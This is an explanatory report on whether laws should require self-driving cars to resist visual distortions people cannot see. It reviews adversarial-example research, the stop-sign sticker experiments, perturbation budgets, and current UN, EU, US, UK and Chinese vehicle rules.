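# Should Self-Driving Cars Be Required to Withstand Visual Distortions That People Cannot See?

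## How a car's vision can fail on changes people do not notice

Self-driving cars use neural networks, programs that learn a task from many examples, to identify lanes, signs, vehicles and people in data from cameras and other sensors. In 2013 researchers showed that a small, deliberate change to a picture can make such a network label it wrongly, even when a person comparing the two pictures can hardly find a difference. Because self-driving cars now rely on similar networks, lawmakers and standards bodies face the question of whether to require that cars withstand changes people cannot see. The answer depends largely on what "cannot see" means.

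This report concerns cars with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human driver's supervision. Driver assistance systems need that supervision. SAE, an engineering association, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5 in its standard J3016. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on driving software (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), summarises these levels. At level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout; the survey's example is Tesla's Autopilot. At level 3, the driver may stop watching while the car stays inside its operating domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its maker designed it for), but must take over on request. A level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no driver inside that domain, and a level 5 car would need none anywhere.

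When a distortion misleads a car's camera but not people, a supervising driver still sees the road correctly and can brake, but a driverless taxi has nobody watching the road who could step in.

### From one camera frame to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, its camera's sensor measures the brightness of the incoming light at each point of a fine grid. An image processor then corrects exposure and colour, reduces noise and often compresses the result. The output is a frame, which is a grid of pixels, each commonly stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue.

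Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, stress the difference between a detector and a classifier. Ignoring this difference causes a good deal of confusion in the field. A classifier takes one picture and returns one label, while a detector has to find the objects in a crowded scene, draw a box around each and label what is in it. The boxes are seldom exact, so a stop sign's position inside its box shifts slightly from one frame to the next.

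Tracking links these detections over time. A car travelling at 30 km/h takes nine seconds to cover the last 75 metres to the sign. In that time, a camera running at 30 frames a second records 270 images of it, so one wrong frame need not matter much. Fusion then combines the camera's findings with those of radar, which measures distance and speed by radio, and lidar, which measures shape and distance by laser. All three sensors detect a parked truck, but the car relies mainly on the camera to read the word on a sign, although a stored map may also list the sign.

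From this combined picture, the system predicts where other road users will go, plans a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre, Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021) describe the usual arrangement as a pipeline of perception, planning and control. Some developers instead train a single network to go from sensor data to driving, which makes the stages harder to separate. Writing in 2022, Shen and colleagues found that approach only in demonstrations, but this may have changed since.

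This chain is long, so laboratory results call for caution. Shen and colleagues point to two gaps. An attacker who can put something on the road still has to make it produce the right change in the pixels, and one network's wrong output still has to persist through the later processing steps before the car does anything dangerous. A network that misses an object far ahead may detect it again in time, and a tracker can keep estimating the object's position during a brief miss.

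### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and used a computer to find very small changes that would make it label them wrongly. This worked for every network and picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. The paper shows altered pictures of different things that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled "ostrich". Another network recognised photographs of cars before the change but not after it.

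They also found that random noise does not have the same effect. On handwritten digits, a network still got 51% of answers right when noise made the digits hardly readable, but none right with adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong. The adversarial changes also carry over between networks. Examples built to fool one small network fooled another of a different size in 20.3% of cases, while somewhat stronger random noise fooled it in none.

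*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation for these failures. Consider a model that multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If every number changes by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is how many numbers the picture holds. The total therefore grows with n, even though each number still changes by only ε.

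A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model scores the picture by taking a weighted sum of them. Shifting each number by 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, in the direction that raises the score has the same effect as shifting about 590 numbers of average weight by the full range. Random noise doesn't do this because its effects on the score mostly cancel. Deep networks are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic applies because designers make the networks close enough to linear for ease of training.

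### The perturbation budget

To say how small a change is, researchers use a perturbation budget, written ε. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, define the permitted pictures as a ball around the original picture x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The subscript p selects a way of measuring distance. With p = ∞, a very common choice, the distance is the largest change to any single number, and the condition becomes

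maxᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε

Every number in the picture may change at once, but none by more than ε.

The usual value is 8/255, which Fort (2025) calls the standard bound in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. For example, if a pixel on the face of a stop sign is stored as red 200, green 30, blue 40, this budget allows red values from 192 to 208, green from 22 to 38 and blue from 32 to 48. Each value can move by about 3% of the full range in either direction, which gives 17 possible values per colour and 4,913 possible colours for the pixel. Nobody would notice such a change to one pixel, but a pattern of these changes across the whole picture can make a car's vision fail.

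People notice changes of this size fairly often. For *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), researchers recruited 330 people online, showed them examples of clean and altered pictures, and asked each person to judge 50 pictures of birds. Participants identified over 80% of the pictures altered by 8/255 and more than half of those altered by 4/255, but they did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

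*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a newer test with a much lower detection rate. Participants knew they were looking for alterations, yet they picked out only 27.4% of pictures altered at a budget of 8 and 42% at a budget of 16. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different pictures and different attacks, but they show that ε alone will not predict what people see.

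A second experiment in the 2026 work supports the same point more directly. Ten people each looked at 40 altered pictures, ten from each of four attack methods, all at a budget of 16. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked for the 20 worst. Participants chose 84% of one method's pictures and only about 30% of those from two others. Because everyone had to choose half, these figures rank the methods but do not measure how often people detect the changes. Still, the differences between methods are large for pictures with the same budget.

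*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reported a behavioural study in which no pixel p-norm (a measure of the difference between two images' pixel values) matched human perception, and neither did several alternative measures. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel p-norms, half of those because other papers had.

These measures can overstate or understate how much a person would notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most pictures, a large one by any of these measures. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures altered within 8/255 and gave them a short list of labels to choose from. Most of the audience called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. Two pictures shown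 in a lecture are weak evidence, but if the effect is real, some changes within the standard budget alter what the picture shows, and a network that changes its answer is hardly at fault. A rule that only specified ε = 8/255 would therefore cover some changes that people notice and miss some that they don't.

### Four meanings of "not perceptible"

Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker must hide from people, ranging from changes nobody could detect to inputs with no restrictions. Adapting their scale to cars, and including what cameras register but people cannot see, gives four meanings of "changes people do not notice" that writers on this subject tend not to distinguish.

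1. The change is too small to see. The faint pixel patterns of Szegedy and colleagues belong here.
2. The change is large, but human eyes do not register it, because the light lies outside the visible band (infrared, for instance) or comes and goes too quickly, as with some flickering lamps.
3. The change is in plain view and looks harmless. A person sees a sticker or a scrawl on a sign and thinks nothing of it.
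4. A person notices the change and judges the scene correctly all the same, as when frost or blur covers a photograph in which the car is still obviously a car.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image should not alter the software's decision if it does not alter a person's. The proposal is meant to cover far more than faint changes. The paper shows pictures of cars under visible distortions that people recognise easily but that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, gets wrong.

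Read strictly, "distortions that people cannot see" covers only the first two meanings. A distortion qualifies if an attentive person looking at the same scene or image would not notice it. If someone with access to the camera feed shifts its values by at most 2/255, the change qualifies, because the survey participants did badly at that level even when they were looking for changes. An infrared lamp aimed at a sign also qualifies, because a person standing at the junction would see an ordinary sign, although an engineer who replays the recording may find an obvious bright patch. Black and white stickers on a stop sign do not qualify, since anyone who looks at the sign can see them.

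### The stop-sign stickers

Altered street signs are perhaps the example that researchers in this field cite most often. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used stickers to try to make a classifier read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They built the classifier themselves and trained it on the 17 most common signs in a US collection, where it reached 91% accuracy. They photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and filmed it with a smartphone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

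With one arrangement of stickers, the classifier gave the wrong speed limit in all the still photographs and 84.8% of the sampled video frames. A graffiti-style version caused this error in 66.67% of the still photographs. Stickers caused a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, to make the intended error in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

The attack that produced these high numbers was neither invisible nor carried out on a self-driving car, though popular accounts often describe it that way. The researchers wanted a change that was "visible, but inconspicuous", and modelled it on the vandalism that drivers are used to ignoring. They also had a practical reason not to make it too faint, because a camera must be able to register it. Gilmer and colleagues call the resulting signs "far from subtle".

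The experiment did not include a self-driving system either. The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less neatly, the rate of the intended error fell to about 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, though the rate of errors of any kind stayed at 90% or more. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the published pictures and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones.

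That rebuttal still holds for the original experiment, but later results contradicted it as a general claim. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method worked on one of the two detectors, and Shen and colleagues count two papers from 2018 with successful physical attacks on camera-based detection.

### Who changes the image, and how

Security researchers describe a set-up like this with a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, can reach and can change. In the sticker experiment, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, can reach the face of one sign, and can change it in ways that passers-by would dismiss as unimportant.

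An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the network and "black-box" if the attacker cannot see inside it. A black-box attacker must either send the network inputs and study its outputs, or build a substitute and hope that distortions that fool the substitute also fool the original, as they sometimes did for Szegedy and colleagues. A stranger at the roadside would normally start with a black-box attack, because carmakers do not publish their networks. Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box setting by arguing that an attacker might reverse-engineer a vehicle's software and that defenders should plan for a strong opponent. They left black-box attacks as an open question.

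A digital attack alters the image data after the camera has recorded it. Dede and colleagues slightly changed every pixel in an image of a scene with two traffic signs, and sign-recognition software then reported more than 100 confident detections. Digital changes can be as fine as the file format allows, but the attacker needs a way into the data. A physical attack alters the scene itself, and the alteration has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary. The faintest changes, which best fit the strict question about distortions people cannot see, are therefore also the hardest to deliver from the roadside.

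Sensor noise, compression, glare and lamp flicker distort images every day without any attacker. These natural corruptions usually do less damage than adversarial changes of the same size, because nobody has tuned them to a network's weak points, but they are far more common. Whether a distortion is adversarial is a separate question from whether people notice it. The stickers were adversarial, but anyone could see them, so a requirement about what people cannot see would not, on its plain wording, apply to them. It would apply to light compression that goes unnoticed, even though nobody designed it to cause errors.

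### Three answers

Supporters of a fixed requirement want a rule that names the distortion, the test and the pass mark, similar to the machine-checkable requirements that Hu and colleagues propose for vision software. Opponents of singling out unnoticed distortion argue, as Gilmer and colleagues do, that a car must already cope with signs that have blown over or gone missing, and that better resistance to faint changes is not worth having if it makes the car worse at reading ordinary signs. Others favour a general duty, which would require the maker to find and manage risks to perception but would not prescribe the test. This is close to the recommendation by Dede and colleagues that developers assess the security and robustness of perception components throughout their life.

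## What vehicle law requires today

Vehicle law mostly imposes a general duty on makers of self-driving cars to look for risks, deal with them and justify the result. Makers largely choose their own tests, subject to checks by an authority. The European Union's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the things AI systems should resist, but it largely exempts vehicles from that requirement. Whether makers must deal with distortions that people don't notice therefore depends on how broadly one interprets duties that lawmakers wrote with other dangers in mind.

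Many of these duties originate in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The forum makes rules for new vehicles under two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, it issues UN Regulations, which use type approval. An authority approves a vehicle model before the maker may sell it, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept that approval. Under the 1998 Agreement, the forum issues Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), which have no effect until a country writes them into its own law. The EU, the UK and Japan belong to both treaties, while the United States and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement.

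### The cyber security regulation

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that contain at least one electronic control unit, whether or not they are self-driving. The maker first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for how it manages cyber security. For each vehicle type, it must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" and implement and test proportionate countermeasures. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the countermeasures on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated as high. The authority must refuse approval if the maker ignored a threat on the regulation's list or failed to protect the vehicle against a risk the maker had identified. Once the vehicles are on the road, the maker must keep monitoring for new attacks and report at least once a year.

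Annex 5 lists the threats, but neither it nor the rest of the regulation mentions altered scenes or adversarial inputs. Two entries concern sensors, and others cover ways of gaining access to a car's data. The table matches these entries with the kinds of distortion that matter for perception.

| What happens | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Countermeasure listed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone installs hardware between camera and computer and alters the frames | 32.1, unauthorised hardware | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
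| Malicious messages travel over the car's internal network | 11.1, malicious internal messages | Consider ways to detect them |
| Light or another signal disturbs a sensor from outside | 16.3, interference with sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Someone changes the physical quantity that a sensor measures | 32.1, manipulated sensor information | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
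| Someone alters a road sign | None that clearly fits | None, though makers must assess "any other relevant risk" |
| Glare, compression or lamp flicker, with no attacker | None | None |

The regulation offers some protection against the faintest distortions, because an attacker normally needs access to the image data to make them, and much of Annex 5 is about preventing that access. But a manufacturer can satisfy these entries with a perception network that would misread every altered frame, as long as nobody can access the data to alter it.

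The countermeasures for the two sensor entries make little sense for a camera. Entry 16.3 appears under a heading about the car's connectivity, and its countermeasure, security controls on systems with remote access, does nothing about an infrared lamp at a junction. Entry 32.1 gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Its countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but a person who shines a lamp at a windscreen never gains access to anything. If a listed countermeasure is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires the maker to find another appropriate one. Elsewhere in the annex, under attempts to get round monitoring systems, UNECE more usefully notes that comparing data from several sources could counter manipulated sensor data. Sensor fusion already does something similar, although it helps little with the words on a sign.

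It is unclear how far the sensor entry extends. The magnet involves no hacking in the usual sense, because the sensor accurately measures a magnetic field that somebody has tampered with. An infrared lamp aimed at a camera works in much the same way, so it would be odd to include the magnet and leave out the lamp. An altered sign differs more from the magnet, because the camera records the scene correctly and the error arises when the network interprets the picture. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a maker could reasonably argue that a sign is not such a component.

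However, the definitions of a threat (any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm) and a vulnerability are both very broad. The risk assessment also has to cover relevant risks that are missing from the list. Researchers have published attacks on traffic-sign recognition since 2017, and a maker of driverless taxis that had never considered them would have difficulty showing that its assessment was exhaustive. The broader reading therefore seems better for the duty to assess. The duty to act is weaker, because countermeasures need only be proportionate. A maker could conclude that such attacks are unlikely, write down its reasons and leave the network as it is.

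Natural corruption, such as lamp flicker or compression, involves no attacker and so is not a cyber threat. If any rules cover it, they are the rules on driving itself.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

At its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, WP.29 approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and GTR No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. Neither binds carmakers yet, although news reports presented them as new global rules. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 Agreement of the draft regulation on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The GTR has no such date. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),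 each member of the 1998 Agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of a GTR into its national rules. A member that finds it cannot do this gives written notice with the reason.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems (ADS) both apply from SAE level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Makers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS. They must also monitor its performance after sale and fit the vehicle with a safety data recorder (UN News, 2026). The central document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. In Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, the evidence comes from a combination of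 simulation, test tracks and public roads. Authorities judge whether the simulations are credible, and they may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

The drafters deliberately avoided a long list of set tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests. His explanation appears in the session reports collected on GlobalAutoRegs' web page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A fixed requirement to withstand distortions that people cannot see would go against this design.

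The rules do set a benchmark. The January draft of the GTR required an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and the June texts keep the comparison with such a driver. A competent driver would still stop at a stop sign lit by an infrared lamp, because people cannot see infrared light, so a car that drives on has performed worse than the benchmark. The same applies to flicker, compression or any other distortion that affects only the camera.

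A maker could answer that the benchmark concerns overall safety. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis causes half as many injuries per kilometre as careful drivers do, but a lamp that nobody notices can make any of its cars ignore a stop sign. The fleet easily passes if the comparison covers all its driving, but it fails if each scene is compared separately, because a careful driver would have stopped at that sign. Draft guidance on the new rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not settle which comparison counts. Under that guidance, the careful driver is a general concept, makers should explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed better than another. The guidance also cannot impose either comparison by itself, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes it as explanation and examples without new obligations.

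The January draft also contained a stricter requirement: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". If somebody tampers with a sign and the car then hits a cyclist, the maker's lawyer would blame the person who tampered, and the cyclist's lawyer would point out that every human driver on that road had read the sign correctly. The draft acknowledged in a footnote that causes are hard to untangle, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's main trade association, pointed out in a letter to NHTSA. The Alliance called the requirement unachievable and, in support, listed limits on any driving system, including sensor obscuration.

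GlobalAutoRegs records a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The drafting group's task includes considering proposals for new provisions, so supporters of a fixed requirement could propose one during this process.

### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings, which would cover natural corruption. Where appropriate, they also need measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget or a test. It also doesn't distinguish between changes people notice and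 changes they don't, so the stickers on the stop sign would fall under it as well as a faint pixel pattern.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to the approval of cars. Article 2(2) exempts products from nearly all of the Act if they fall under the older laws listed in Section B of Annex I. That list includes the EU's two main vehicle laws, the type-approval regulation of 2018 and the General Safety Regulation of 2019. The exemption was meant to avoid adding a second approval procedure to the existing one.

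The Act's requirements can still affect cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amended the two vehicle laws so that the European Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes certain further rules about AI systems that serve as safety components. The Commission could add a test for adversarial examples to the approval rules for automated vehicles, or require makers to cover such examples in their documents. It could also decide that the existing rules are enough, because it has to take the requirements into account but not adopt them. Until the Commission writes such rules, the amendments impose nothing on makers.

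Such a clause would naturally belong in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles and is based on one of the two amended laws. The regulation contains performance requirements and tests, but according to its fifth recital (EUR-Lex), these need a supplement because automated driving systems are so complex. The maker must therefore also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to passengers and other road users in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. A scenario in which lamp flicker hides a traffic light seems relevant on any ordinary understanding. The maker and the authority would have to settle whether a deliberately altered sign is relevant.

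The EU also makes UN Regulation No. 155 compulsory for new cars, so European carmakers already have to carry out its risk assessment even though Article 15 does not apply to them.

### The United States

American vehicle law works differently, and this affects which of the three answers is practical. The maker certifies that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves the car before sale. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires these standards to be stated in objective terms so that makers can check their own compliance.

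In its letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the main problem with the GTR is that nobody has yet agreed on how to measure a competent and careful driver, so a manufacturer cannot certify that its car meets that standard. The association would prefer objective metrics and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. It also objects that the safety case and management system requirements would regulate a company's internal processes, whereas federal standards traditionally govern vehicle performance. It still supported ratifying the GTR, and suggested that NHTSA put the procedural parts into other kinds of rules.

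The trade association's reasoning, though not about adversarial examples, implies that a fixed requirement fits American law better than a general duty does. A fixed requirement would be objective in the statute's sense, whatever its other faults, while a general duty would face the same objections as the safety case. Europe's position is nearly the reverse because its authorities are used to judging documents and arguments.

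At present, American makers face neither kind of rule. NHTSA has studied how its existing standards apply to vehicles with an ADS, and its *Notice and Request for Comment* on that research covers 81 of those standards. They deal with the performance of equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and predate the idea of a car that reads signs for itself. In *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, issued in 2022, NHTSA advised makers to consider the risk that someone manipulates what sensors receive. Its examples included modified road signs, blinded cameras and false detections by machine learning. The guidance is voluntary, but it describes the problem more directly than anything in UN Regulation No. 155.

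NHTSA can also order a recall after vehicles are on the road if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicles meet every standard. It could plausibly do so for a car that regularly missed traffic lights because of flicker. A recall would be harder to justify for a car that someone could fool only with a carefully prepared pattern, because the agency would have to show that the risk was unreasonable, presumably without a record of crashes.

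### Britain and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark as the UN texts. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally on its own. To help decide what counts as safe, the government must publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The dispute over whether to make this comparison overall or scene by scene therefore arises in Britain too. The government could resolve it without new legislation by including resistance to distortions that affect only cameras in the principles or in the detailed requirements for authorisation.

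China relies more on detailed technical standards. Its mandatory standard for vehicle cyber security, GB 44495-2024, requires a management system, as UN Regulation No. 155 does, but adds technical requirements and tests for four areas: external connections, communications, software updates and data. None of these concerns the scene in front of a camera. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country was preparing a national regulation on automated driving based on the draft GTR "with additional and more detailed provisions". China may therefore be the most likely of the large car markets to write specific perception tests into law, though the representative's remark did not mention distortion.

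### The dispute over the UN's list of AI risks

An informal working group on artificial intelligence under WP.29, with chairs from Britain, Japan and the United States, is holding the most explicit discussion of adversarial inputs in vehicle regulation. WP.29 had already adopted general considerations on AI in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), these recommended that software updates from AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without a new certification. This could matter for robustness, because retraining a perception network to resist a newly discovered attack may also change how it handles ordinary signs.

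The working group's task is to write a reference document that describes how carmakers use AI in safety systems, what can go wrong and how to manage it. Most of the argument has been over the list of risks. In April 2026 the group was considering a catalogue of 23 risks, each matched with existing standards or frameworks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, the European association of suppliers, submitted a contribution with 14 risks. A consolidated draft followed in May. Its numbering suggests that "adversarial input manipulation", risk 6.1, was grouped with the operational risks, as was concept drift, a network's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data.

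On 1 June France wrote that it supported keeping risk 6.1 and risk 3.5, unreliable uncertainty estimation, in which a network gives a poor indication of how certain its output is. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes France's comment and the others submitted for the June meeting. Someone had probably suggested removing these risks, since a government seldom argues for keeping an item otherwise, but the summaries don't identify who.

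The two industry associations are the obvious candidates, but the evidence is thin. Their April list was nine risks shorter, which can result from merging entries as well as deleting them, and the changes they requested on 2 June concerned other items. They wanted to remove a paragraph on systematic differences in performance, revise the one on concept drift, and reduce the table of countermeasures to the titles of standards. France also opposed an industry proposal on how to explain countermeasures for lack of robustness. That disagreement is better documented than the one about risk 6.1, and may matter more in practice, because makers have little to act on when a risk has no described countermeasure.

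Other comments show that members disagree about the document's purpose. AAPC, which represents American carmakers, wanted neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulatory requirements. Canada asked for fuller descriptions of several risks, including lack of resilience. Germany and Japan went furthest, proposing to add recommended requirements for AI, including defined test criteria and thresholds, along with a check for AI-specific risks that existing standards do not cover. The summary of their proposal mentions no particular distortion, but a test criterion with a threshold makes up most of a fixed requirement.

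There may also be a procedural reason to take adversarial inputs off the list. GlobalAutoRegs reports that WP.29's working party on automated vehicles had earlier agreed to have its cyber security group handle the cyber security risks of AI. OICA's expert remarked in the same discussion that AI raised issues beyond cyber security. An adversarial example needs an attacker, as a cyber threat does, but it also exploits a weakness in what a network has learned, which passwords and encryption can't repair. The subject will go unaddressed if each group leaves it to the other.

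The experts revised the draft twice at their meeting in London on 3 and 4 June before sending a further version to WP.29. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they limited the main section on uses to driving functions and moved risks that are present throughout a system's life into the main chapters. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the version WP.29 received. The summary lists risks by stage of development and mentions seven that apply to the whole system. It doesn't mention adversarial inputs, but it is only a few lines long, so the omission doesn't prove that the experts deleted them from the draft.

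The document's structure has since changed again. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal of 21 July to replace the risk-by-risk discussion with recurring themes from international standards and move the table of countermeasures to an annex. The draft of 28 August followed this approach. WP.29 has extended the group's mandate by a year. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists further meetings in Tokyo in October, online in November and in Washington in January, with a formal document due at WP.29's session in June 2027.

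A reference document does not bind carmakers, but it could influence how authorities apply the rules that do. An official deciding whether a risk assessment was exhaustive, or whether a safety case covered the relevant scenarios, will probably look for an agreed list of what can go wrong. If that list includes adversarial input manipulation, a carmaker that left it out will have to explain why, rather than the official having to argue that it should have been covered.

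## The case for a fixed requirement

Supporters of a fixed requirement consider the general duties in current law too weak for a car without a driver. They mainly argue that a car that replaces a driver should not fail where the driver would have coped. They can add that every car in a fleet has the same weakness, that bystanders cannot report a distortion they do not notice, and that manufacturers have little commercial reason to fix the problem voluntarily. They also have a precedent, because cars must already keep working in electromagnetic fields that no driver perceives.

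Few people seem to ask for the strict version, though. The public bodies and researchers who want firmer rules have mostly proposed something looser.

### A car should not fail where its driver would not

The argument from parity between car and driver has three premises:

1. An ADS takes over the whole driving task, including the job of seeing.
2. Other road users are entitled to the care that a competent driver would have shown them at that place and moment.
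3. A competent driver would have judged the distorted scene correctly.

If all three premises hold, a car that misjudges the scene exposes people to a danger that a human driver would not have posed. Supporters conclude that the law should forbid this. The first premise is true by definition. The second amounts to comparing the car with a human driver scene by scene, which the new UN rules neither require nor rule out. Supporters would say that a cyclist hit at a stop sign does not benefit from the crashes the same fleet avoided elsewhere.

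*Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a policy brief from the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives this way of thinking some official support. It notes that AI has failed, both by accident and under attack, in situations that would not have confused a human driver. For example, a car in Taiwan drove into an overturned truck in 2020, possibly because its cameras registered the truck's white roof as an overexposed part of the picture. That car had only driver assistance, and its driver may have relied on it too much. The brief also says that highly automated vehicles could avoid accidents in situations that people find hard. A strict scene-by-scene comparison would count an automated car's extra failures but not those successes.

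### Are people really unaffected?

The third premise is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures of animals and vegetables for about 63 milliseconds each. A burst of random patterns followed each picture, and the participant then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The researchers had altered some of the pictures to fool ten neural networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. They could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is four times the usual limit and large enough to notice.

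Any change of that size might make a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment included a control. For some pictures, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of change the same but broke the match between the alteration and the picture. These control pictures had almost no effect on networks. People did worse on the adversarial pictures, where the alteration was upright. In the cat and dog trials, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the controls.

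In another test, both answer choices were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People picked the targeted animal more often than expected by chance, so the alterations did more than degrade the image.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same 38 people's results again and gives the size of the effect. The adversarial version raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. The effect is real, but the viewing conditions were harsh. A car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre in 63 milliseconds, and a driver approaching a sign normally has several seconds to look at it.

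Elsayed and colleagues found that their alterations generally did not change people's judgements when they had unlimited time. In the later work, however, about 50 people sorted cats from dogs without a time limit and got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that an alteration of this size may simply have covered up parts of the picture that people needed.

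Veerabadran and colleagues then ran new experiments with smaller changes, which bear more directly on distortions that people cannot see. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 online participants, who viewed two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. The budgets for the changes ranged from 2 to 16. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants were asked which looked more like a cat. The question has no obvious answer, so only the alteration is left to influence the choice.

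At a budget of 2, people chose the version that the alteration favoured in 52% of trials, about 2 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that played no part in making the pictures favoured the same version in 85.3% of trials, about 35 points above chance. The human effect grew with the budget and is too consistent across experiments to dismiss as luck. Inattentive participants would have pulled the human figure towards 50%, but the researchers consider this a minor factor.

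People are not immune to these distortions, and defenders of parity are wrong if they claim otherwise. But the argument for parity requires only that people still judge the scene correctly, and participants mostly did. When they had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. A faint pattern might make a stop sign look very slightly more like another sign to a driver, who would still read it as a stop sign and brake. None of the participants was driving or looking at road scenes, so applying the result to traffic takes some extrapolation.

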